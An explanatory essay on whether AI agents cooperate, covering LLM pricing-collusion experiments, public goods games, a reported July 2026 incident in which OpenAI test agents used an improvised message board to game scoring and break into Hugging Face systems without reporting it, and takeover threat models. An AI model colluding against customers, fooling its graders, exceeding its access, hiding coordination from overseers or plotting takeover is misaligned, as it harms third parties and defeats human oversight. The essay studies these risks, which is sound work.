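Copies that inspect and reset each other do so because their owner arranged it. Critics would find it harder to explain agents with separate jobs working together without being asked. This has happened in simulated markets, where agents setting prices for rival sellers kept prices high without discussing it. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI also cooperated without being asked, on a much larger scale. In other experiments, though, agents did not cooperate even when they could have gained by it.

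*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AIs can go wrong: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people want them to compete. An experiment on one of these may provide little evidence about the other two, so each experiment has to be matched to the claim it can test.

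### How rivals keep prices high without talking

Tacit collusion means that agents act for their joint benefit, against a third party, without an explicit agreement. When sellers do it, the third party is their customers. Suppose two sellers each make a product for 1 a unit, and each sells this many units a week:

13 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price)

If both charge 5, neither can earn more by changing its price, so 5 is the competitive price. Their combined profit is highest if both charge 7. A seller's weekly profit is:

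| | Rival charges 7 | Rival charges 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 7 | 36 | 24 |
| Seller charges 5 | 40 | 32 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so sellers that competed for only one week would each charge 5. But suppose they compete every week, and each charges 7 until the other undercuts it, then charges 5 for good. A seller that undercuts gains 4 this week and loses 4 in every later week. If it values a unit of next week's profit at δ units of this week's, it sticks to the high price as long as

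4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + … ≥ 4

which holds when δ is at least 0.5. The price war doesn't have to last for ever. Two weeks of low prices are enough if δ is at least about 0.62.

The threat is credible without a court or a binding commitment, because charging 5 is the most profitable reply to a rival who charges 5. But each seller has to notice when the other cuts its price and care enough about future profit. Collusion also gets harder as the number of sellers grows. In the textbook case where the cheapest seller gets every customer, each of N sellers can either keep 1/N of the profit every week or undercut the others and take almost all of it once. The required δ is therefore 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five.

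### From trial and error to language models

Early experiments used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward in each situation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had such programs compete on price in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they couldn't communicate. They punished a price cut for a limited period and then gradually returned to cooperating. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of sellers.

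Programs like these often need long training, and a competitor may be able to exploit them. Language models can set prices straight away, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether they would also collude. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes that experiment in detail and then repeats it with a newer model.

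Two copies of GPT-4 each set prices for one seller over 300 periods. Each saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, but not the formula for demand. The agents couldn't message each other, but each could leave notes for itself between periods. The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two prompts, both of which told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The first prompt warned against anything that would undermine profitability, while the second encouraged exploration and pointed out that a lower price can bring more sales. According to Garra, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, and the first sometimes led to prices above even what a monopolist would charge.

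The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this worry affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing the worry, and let the agent choose again. It then chose a significantly higher price. Agents also tended to follow a rival's price increases and cuts with their own, as they would if they were rewarding and punishing each other. This makes it less likely that the high prices were just a habit shared by two copies of one model.

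### How robust the high prices are

Garra's repetition with DeepSeek-V3.1 found a weaker effect. With the first prompt, 16 of the 21 runs ended above the competitive price, but only one ended above the monopoly price. With the second, only 6 runs ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below that level. So a few words about exploring and undercutting removed most of the collusion. The two sellers' prices still moved closely together, often near the competitive level, which suggests that agents can follow each other's prices without raising them much.

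The choice of model matters at least as much. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares nine model families in two-seller markets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in more than 98% of rounds, while openly available models clustered below that level. One of them, Llama-3.1 8B, kept selling below cost under one of the prompts, which is a sign of incompetence more than fierce competition. A weak model's failure to collude is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one would fail.

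An owner might also produce collusion without intending to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with ordinary prompts colluded only on average, and their prices were unstable. An automatic procedure then rewrote the prompts to increase profit. After three rounds, prices were steadier and the agents shared the profit more evenly. The rewritten prompts included advice to keep discounts stable relative to the rival and to avoid ties. This was close to an instruction to collude, though it came from a search for higher profit.

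In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers themselves. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit and "short-sighted" agents to maximise short-term profit. None of the agents knew the demand formula.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
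|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

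These results fit the theory fairly well. Collusion weakened when one agent gave less weight to the future or had less information about its rival's prices. With five sellers, collusion did not develop before the experiment ended. Three sellers raised prices more than two did, but took longer to do so. Part of that larger rise may come from a lower starting point, since an extra seller normally lowers the competitive price.

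Unequal ability did surprisingly little to hinder cooperation. The larger model (32 billion weights) settled on a high price and the smaller one (14 billion) followed, so the pair took longer than two equal models but reached almost the same result. Critics who expect differences between AIs to prevent deals therefore have a stronger argument in unequal information and patience than in unequal ability. A difference in design also helped keep prices down, because the Q-learning programs couldn't interpret the language models' attempts to signal cooperation.

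Keppo and colleagues say that their main findings also held for GPT-5-mini, and that its agents responded to prompts telling them to avoid collusion. Garra found that such a warning lowered prices, but not all the way to the competitive level. Charging the agents expected damages for high prices brought prices close to that level, and adding a seller that priced at random pushed them lower still.

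The pricing studies are evidence against the view that agents with competing interests need explicit agreements or outside enforcement to cooperate. They don't show that AIs cooperate this way more easily than people, since economists developed the theory of tacit collusion to explain human firms. The markets studied also make cooperation unusually easy. The sellers are usually alike, so an equal split is the obvious one, and they meet hundreds of times, so they can retaliate quickly and at little cost. An agreement to merge or divide territory may happen only once, and if one party breaks it by seizing everything, the others can't punish it by cutting prices later.

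### Reasoning models that kept their tokens

Public goods games test cooperation in larger groups. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents running on the same model play one for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to give to a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally among the group's members, whatever each had given.

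In a group of seven, a token in the pool is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it. An agent therefore earns most by giving nothing, but if everybody does so, each earns 40 tokens a round instead of the 52 that full cooperation would bring. (Both figures include 20 tokens for a second stage.)

Before giving, each agent also chose between two groups. In one, members could use their second-stage tokens to reward or punish each other. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took 3 away. An agent that gives nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15.4. If all seven agents had joined this group and six had each spent 1 token punishing a free rider, the free rider would have lost 18 tokens, more than it gained. So the agents could enforce cooperation at little cost if they chose to.

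Groups of agents running on Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, gave 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment with a similar design. Almost all of these agents joined the group with rewards and punishments. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gave 5.4 tokens on average and gave 5 or fewer 69% of the time. It chose the group with punishments only 28% of the time. One o1-mini agent wrote that its best strategy in the other group was to free-ride, because that group had no way to enforce cooperation.

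The paper's title slightly overstates the pattern. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, behaved differently at each effort setting. At medium effort, it never free-rode, but kept giving about 11 tokens without adjusting. At high effort, it gave 12.6 tokens on average but earned only 37 a round, less than if nobody had given anything. This was because each punishment destroys 4 tokens in total, and the punishments together destroyed more than cooperation had produced. The 37-token figure comes from a single run, as does the result for o1-preview, which free-rode about half the time.

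People in the earlier experiment used more punishments than rewards, while every model did the reverse. In this game a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so rewards can encourage generosity but can't penalize free riding.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their rates of free riding don't describe current systems. But the experiment's design helps to explain why DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, cooperated so readily on prices. The DeepSeek-R1 agents had a long-run goal and faced a rival they could recognise and retaliate against. The public goods agents had no stated goal, and the game shuffled their identities every round, so an agent couldn't build a reputation or punish a particular free rider later. Better reasoning may make agents follow their incentives more closely, in which case whether they cooperate depends on the rules of the game.

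### Agents that want the same thing

Unlike free riding, miscoordination can happen without a conflict between what is good for the agent and what is good for the group. Hammond and colleagues' report includes a driving case study on failures of "zero-shot" coordination, in which agents have to coordinate with partners they have never practised with.

Two cars meeting on a narrow road illustrate the difficulty. Both need to pass safely, and they do if both pull to their own left or both to their own right. If one has learned always to pull left and the other always to pull right, they collide every time, whereas cars that chose at random would collide only half the time. Each car's rule works perfectly among cars trained the same way, so testing a car with copies of itself would never have revealed the problem. Like the agents with different ideas of fairness, these cars were trained separately,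 but neither has anything to gain from its own rule.

Agents running on the same model avoid much of this difficulty because they have already learned the same conventions. The most striking case so far of agents cooperating without being told to involved agents that shared a model.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is their account.

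OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages that others could read. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. Around 95% ran on one internal OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

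The agents had a strong reason to help each other. Many had received tasks that accidentally had no valid solution, and they were looking for a general way to fool the automatic scoring. One agent's success did not hurt the others. They had no prize to divide and no weight w to agree on, and METR found only a few explicit trades among tens of thousands of messages. The incident therefore tests whether similar agents can communicate and divide up work, not whether agents with opposed goals can bargain.

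The agents' communication and division of labour are evidence against critics who expect even agents with matching goals to coordinate poorly. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. The agent that started the board later passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often delegated parts of their work further. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

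The agents developed conventions as they needed them. They marked who was responsible for shared files, posted requests to wait, and could veto each other's plans. When a file that a team depended on disappeared and its owner didn't respond, another agent announced that it would upload a replacement, waited for objections, and then uploaded it. The owner thanked it on returning. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it should email a researcher for access to a dataset. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

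The coordination also failed in familiar ways. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then treated their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a request to wait. An agent mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

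A larger failure came from the agents' shared but mistaken belief that the scoring process would check how each of them had reached its answer. They put much of their joint effort into defeating this check, which OpenAI hadn't implemented. Hundreds of agents working together didn't correct the mistake, perhaps because they were nearly identical and relied on the same published description of the tests. METR judged that the group reached some intermediate goals that no agent of similar ability would have reached alone, but the group never found the general method it was looking for. METR couldn't tell how much the coordination helped overall and how much it distracted the agents.

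Unlike o1-mini in the public goods game, the agents on the board didn't seem to free-ride. They posted discoveries that were useless for their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had little time left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero" before agreeing to end its run for the group. Some agreed only after others pressured them. The agent that had first proposed one kind of risky experiment withdrew its own shortly before submitting, because it decided the risk to its task outweighed the value of the information.

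It isn't clear how far this cooperation was spontaneous. Nobody had asked the agents to form a group or attack Hugging Face, but a researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. METR didn't investigate whether this explained their behaviour. The agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. METR used an AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to the AI, 97 were interested in the scoring process, 25 had been directly assigned, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and METR didn't check the classifications in detail. METR also warns that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it used to read most of the records, may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

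Much less is known about the agents that stayed out. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but many of them were probably not active at the time. Of 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part, some perhaps only briefly. That leaves at most about 50 that could have joined but didn't. METR describes one that explicitly refused after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious and should be avoided. Others had doubts but carried on, or avoided only the most harmful steps.

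The investigators' records cover only agents that used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so these were a small minority. The records don't show how many of the rest never found the board and how many saw it and ignored it. The high participation rate therefore applies only to agents that had already chosen to work with others.

A single agent could have exposed the whole project by telling a human what the others were doing. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered this and found between three and six, but none of them did it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one.

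## Whether friction between AIs protects people or endangers them

Critics who think advanced AIs would struggle to make and keep agreements disagree about whether this would be good for people. Distrust among AIs could protect people by leading some AIs to report others. If one of the agents on OpenAI's message board had done so, people might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. But distrust could also start fights between AIs in which people get hurt.

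### A law that AIs would need too

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argues that people should rely on law more than on shared values to live safely with robots. He wrote it after a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want to know whether they could trade there and whether the locals would leave their lives and belongings alone, not how the locals had answered a survey about values.

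Hanson argued that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them as productive partners who settle disputes by law. Later, people would have few skills to sell and would live off their property, like the retiree in the analogy that Dai criticised. But robots with different goals would still have disputes among themselves. If they settled these under the same law that protected people's property, people could live comfortably in a world they no longer ran. This argument depends on friction between AIs, because AIs that could settle everything effortlessly would have no use for law.

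AIs might keep the law for themselves and drop the part that protects people. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive suggests they might not, because each AI would then have to worry about losing its own property. The other 49 US states could amend the constitution to take everything Alaskans own, worth roughly $1 trillion, and would easily win a civil war over it. Guive thinks they refrain mainly because everybody else's property would then look less safe, and people would stop working and investing.

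How well this protects people depends on how much they own. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, and AIs own the rest and could take h without a fight. If the loss of trust then shrinks the economy by a fraction f, the AIs end up with 1 − f instead of 1 − h, so the theft pays whenever f is smaller than h. People who own 5% are safe if robbing them would shrink the economy by more than 5%, but for people who own 80%, the loss would have to exceed 80%. Hanson's retirees, with a small share of a vast economy, would therefore be safer than people who still owned most of the world after losing the power to defend it.

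The difficulties of merging weaken Dai's reply that AIs would need no law among themselves, but another reply doesn't depend on merging. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that AIs could respect each other's property while taking people's, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for collecting a hen's eggs. It also argues that if a city's laws gave most of the property to mice, the human residents would still soon hold nearly all the power.

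If AIs acquire property under human law, they can rob people only by changing rules that they also rely on. Hens lack this protection because they have never owned anything under the law that farmers use among themselves. But "only AIs may own things" is also a simple rule, and AIs might all switch to it together. Guive thinks this less likely if many kinds of AI gradually join organisations that also include people. He notes that Amazon is much better at coordinating than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but doesn't rob him. This comparison is less reassuring because Amazon doesn't control the police, as AIs might. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly objects that Hanson assumes too readily that legal incentives will still protect people once AIs have most of the hard power.

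Some writers would therefore give AIs legal rights before they have that power. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law leaves people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma where each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that both sides gain from many small deals and have more to lose from a fight. This might make AIs more willing to keep the peace, but it would also give them more resources to fight with if they decided not to.

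### Competition as a check

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson also relied on competition. He argued that people mostly harm each other through relationships such as employer and worker or landlord and tenant, and that being able to go elsewhere limits the harm. As AIs take over these roles, he expected them to have AI competitors and people to have AI advisers. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending them to waiting passengers, the firm will quickly notice and replace it. An AI that runs a whole firm or army could do more damage before its owners cut it off, but human managers and generals also stage coups. Hanson thought the usual safeguards were mostly sufficient. For AIs that drive cars or planes, he suggested liability insurance.

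Insurance works best when accidents happen independently. Suppose each of 100 firms has a 1% chance of losing control of its AI in a given year. If these losses are independent, the chance of ten or more in one year is less than one in ten million. If the AIs act together, there is a 1% chance that all 100 firms lose control at once. The average is one loss a year in both cases, but no insurer could cover 100 at the same time.

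Hanson's argument therefore depends on AIs not acting together. In a 2022 forum exchange with Kokotajlo, he said he could believe that AIs would become powerful, but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against people. Kokotajlo had compared people to horses, which lost out to a species that coordinated better. Hanson answered that horses hadn't built humans or brought them into a horse society where each human started out serving a particular horse.

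Kokotajlo replied with an imaginary island empire that European traders reach in 1500. Cliffs surround the island, so no army can land without permission. The islanders buy European goods and hire European workers, but they forbid themselves to learn European languages or ideas, which stands for people's inability to keep up with AIs. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run the economy. Kokotajlo found it very implausible that the islanders would still be in charge just because the Europeans had started out working for them.

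This is a good answer to Hanson's point about AIs starting out as servants, but it doesn't show that the Europeans would act as one group. The islanders would be in trouble even if the Europeans were divided, because each faction might find them easy to rob and none would have much reason to defend them.

### Whether people would have time to react

Barnett expects AIs to gradually get better at coordinating. If AI activity comes under common control slowly, people can notice the harm before it becomes extreme and pull back if it is too great. Barnett also argues that law and trade emerge fairly reliably among agents of unequal power, because even the strong usually do better with them than with war. A comment under *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* applies the same argument to people and AIs, citing Fearon's work on war.

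In Fearon's account, a rising power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. People would be the declining side, so they might fight now or try to stop the AIs from growing stronger. This danger is smaller if the AIs gain strength slowly, as Barnett expects, rather than suddenly, because a side has reason to start a preventive war only if it would lose more by waiting than by fighting.

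People are less certain to notice the danger. AIs planning a coup have no reason to act until they are likely to succeed, and they could hide their ability to work together until then. Their ability might grow gradually while its effects appeared all at once. Events could also move very quickly, as they did on OpenAI's message board in July 2026. Even people who saw the danger might not restrict teamwork among AIs, because a company that did so would lose business to competitors that didn't.

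### Rivals that spoil each other's plans

Other critics expect AIs to get in each other's way, whether or not people react in time. One version of this view, the battle royale argument, assumes that each AI wants to fill the universe with something different, which makes them all enemies. Even two versions of the same product can be enemies, because an AI that wants blue paperclips gets nothing if its updated version wins and makes red ones. Each AI gains strength by waiting, but new rivals keep appearing.

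In a simple model, an AI's chance of final victory is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AIs that then compete for victory. Suppose the chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of AIs starts at one and grows by half every year. The AI does best to strike after seven years, when it is certain to defeat humanity but has about a 6% chance of final victory because 17 AIs are competing. If the two growth rates are swapped, its chance of final victory falls every year, so it should attack at once, although it will almost certainly fail. The writer who proposed the model thought the swapped case was more likely because takeovers would be hard. In that case, people would see a series of feeble attacks and could prepare for stronger ones.

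AIs might also inform on each other to win people's trust, or join forces with people against whichever AI was closest to winning. The writer gave an example of why an alliance between two AIs would be unstable. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of final victory. If one attacks first, its chance is 51% and the other's is 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. So each does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

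This alliance is easier to save than it looks, because attacking first gains an AI only one percentage point. If both AIs posted bonds worth slightly more than that, neither would gain by breaking the peace. A commenter objected that the AIs needn't fight, because they could agree to make purple paperclips, or 70% red and 30% blue. Hidden information and broken promises can prevent such deals, as Fearon showed, but different goals alone aren't enough to. The argument is also weaker if most AIs are copies of one model or were trained similarly, since they might then want much the same thing.

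Rivalry between AIs could also seriously harm people even when it stops a takeover. Under the battle royale argument, an AI might arrange for a competitor to kill hundreds or thousands of people so that frightened governments would slow the development of further rivals.

The first powerful AI may have no rivals left to restrain it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first AI tries to disable the second. The attack succeeds if it takes less time than the gap between the two AIs' arrivals plus the time the second needs to build a defence. If an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the second AI arrives 15 days after the first, both survive. If the second AI arrives 60 days after the first, the first one wins.

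### What the European powers had in common

Kokotajlo argued that AIs would probably stage a coup together once they were likely to succeed, even if they coordinated no better than people do. In the discussion under Dai's 2019 post, he had compared AIs to the European powers, which divided up much of the world even though they fought one another. He imagined somebody with Hanson's views advising a Native American tribe to sign treaties and rely on the laws that kept the peace among Europeans, which would have been disastrous.

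The European powers had a lot in common when they divided up their colonies. They recognised each other as states and had established ways of making treaties. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed on a line between their overseas claims, and at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 European governments settled rules for claiming territory in Africa. AIs from different developers might have as much in common, since they learn from much of the same text. But people wrote most of that text, so AIs might also find people easy to understand and deal with.

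Some local peoples gained from alliances or from European rivalry. The Tlaxcalans, who helped Spain defeat the Aztecs, kept privileges under Spanish rule that other peoples didn't have. Siam stayed independent partly because Britain and France preferred a buffer between their colonies, though it lost territory to both.

Guive points out that conquerors rarely took everything. Under British rule in India, some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. He thinks Tasmania is the most plausible case where taking everything served the colonisers' interests, because in his account they found no authorities there to negotiate with. He concludes that people would be in most danger if they suddenly faced a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs.

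One of Guive's examples is less comforting than he suggests. The Cherokees had treaties with the US government and had adopted many of the farming methods it encouraged, but Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway. Guive blames racist ideology and a shortage of police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He adds that other tribes then found American offers harder to trust, which made later wars worse. So the US did suffer for breaking its word, but that didn't save the Cherokees. Friction among the Americans also hurt the Cherokees, because the government couldn't keep its promises to them without controlling its own settlers.

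Kokotajlo's analogy also requires AIs to see people as outsiders. It shows that rivals can cooperate against outsiders, but not that AIs would have a reason to cooperate against people. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay compared AIs to smart people, who could overpower everybody else if they united but don't think of themselves as a group. AIs might likewise side with particular people against other AIs. Another commenter replied that without many reliably aligned AIs, other outcomes might be just as bad for people as a united AI front. Kokotajlo expects AIs to differ systematically from people, and he expects any faction to find its human members more of a burden as AIs grow stronger.

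### How much coordination a takeover needs

To merge, AIs must agree on the weight w, check their successor and hand over their assets safely. A takeover requires only that a few AIs act at about the same time and the others don't interfere.

Suppose five AIs each control 15% of the world's power and people control the other 25%. Three of the AIs together have 45%, enough to overpower people if the other two stay out. If those two side with people, the defenders have 55% and probably win. But if each AI's share later grows to 18% and people's falls to 10%, three AIs have 54% against 46% for everyone else, and the other two can no longer save people by siding with them.

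The three AIs don't even have to agree on what happens afterwards. Suppose the shares are the original ones and the other two AIs stay out. If the three split people's 25% equally, each ends up with 23.3%. Even if they distrust each other so much that there is a 30% chance they fight over the spoils and each loses half of what it has, each still expects 19.8%, well above the 15% it started with.

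Friction makes the takeover less attractive. If the plotters lose everything when it fails, they need at least a 64% chance of success to make it worthwhile, or 76% if they risk a later fight among themselves. But they might reach 76% by waiting until they are stronger. Human plotters have often overthrown a government and then turned on each other.

Much of the case against merging therefore has little bearing on takeovers. Two neural networks that can't verify a successor can still agree on a date, or each notice that the other is about to act. The agents that colluded on prices had no way to verify each other either. But a takeover offers no later rounds in which to punish a cheat, and one informer, whom people can reward, could ruin it. One commenter in the forum debates also noted that developers have good reason to inspect their own AIs closely, but little reason to let a rival's AI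 do so. Developers might then understand the plotting AIs better than the AIs understand each other.

### When the fight itself is the danger

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk worry that AIs might harm people by fighting each other, even if none of them wants to take over. The Center's main concern is s-risks, which DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes as risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. The Center considers deliberately inflicted suffering to be among the largest of these risks, even after allowing for how unlikely it is. An AI might inflict such suffering to carry out a threat. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) warned that the losses from failed bargains may grow massively as the parties become more capable.

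Torges used the Cuban Missile Crisis to show why aligned AIs could still fight. Both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and each would probably have preferred to surrender completely, yet they came close to war. He doubted that superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev would have been certain to avoid war. They could start with different but equally reasonable assumptions about how opponents behave, so one might mistake the other's sincere threat for a bluff.

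AIs might also disagree about what is fair. Torges cites experiments in which one person offers to share some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Western students offered 42% to 48% on average, depending on the study, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Separately trained AIs might differ in similar ways. Torges considers it weakly supported that such differences harm cooperation between cultures, because any harm may simply come from distrust of strangers.

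In Fearon's model, the more two sides would lose in a war, the more room they have for a deal. This is one reason for optimism, but harm to bystanders widens the bargaining range only if the two sides care about it. If they don't, the range stays the same even if bystanders would lose ten times the value of the prize. The greatest danger to people therefore comes from wars in which AIs would lose little. For example, an AI with copies in many places might be mostly unharmed by a war that destroyed power stations and farmland.

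Alignment with particular owners protects only the people those owners care about. An AI that served one country faithfully might still accept a high risk of ruin for its neighbours. Its rivals would also have a reason to threaten the people it was protecting, because threatening people works as blackmail only if the AI cares about them.

The two sides of this debate therefore recommend nearly opposite remedies. Torges thinks developers could prevent such conflicts by making their systems compatible or by building one system together, and he prefers the joint system on altruistic grounds. Clifton also thought at first glance that a single dominant actor would mean less conflict, though he doubted it was that simple. But one dominant AI would end the competition that Hanson relies on. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If there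 were only one powerful AI, there would be a 90% chance that it didn't share them, whereas if there were many, about a tenth would. The two philosophers tentatively prefer having many AIs, but they acknowledge that people could become a "civilian casualty" if the AIs kept fighting each other.
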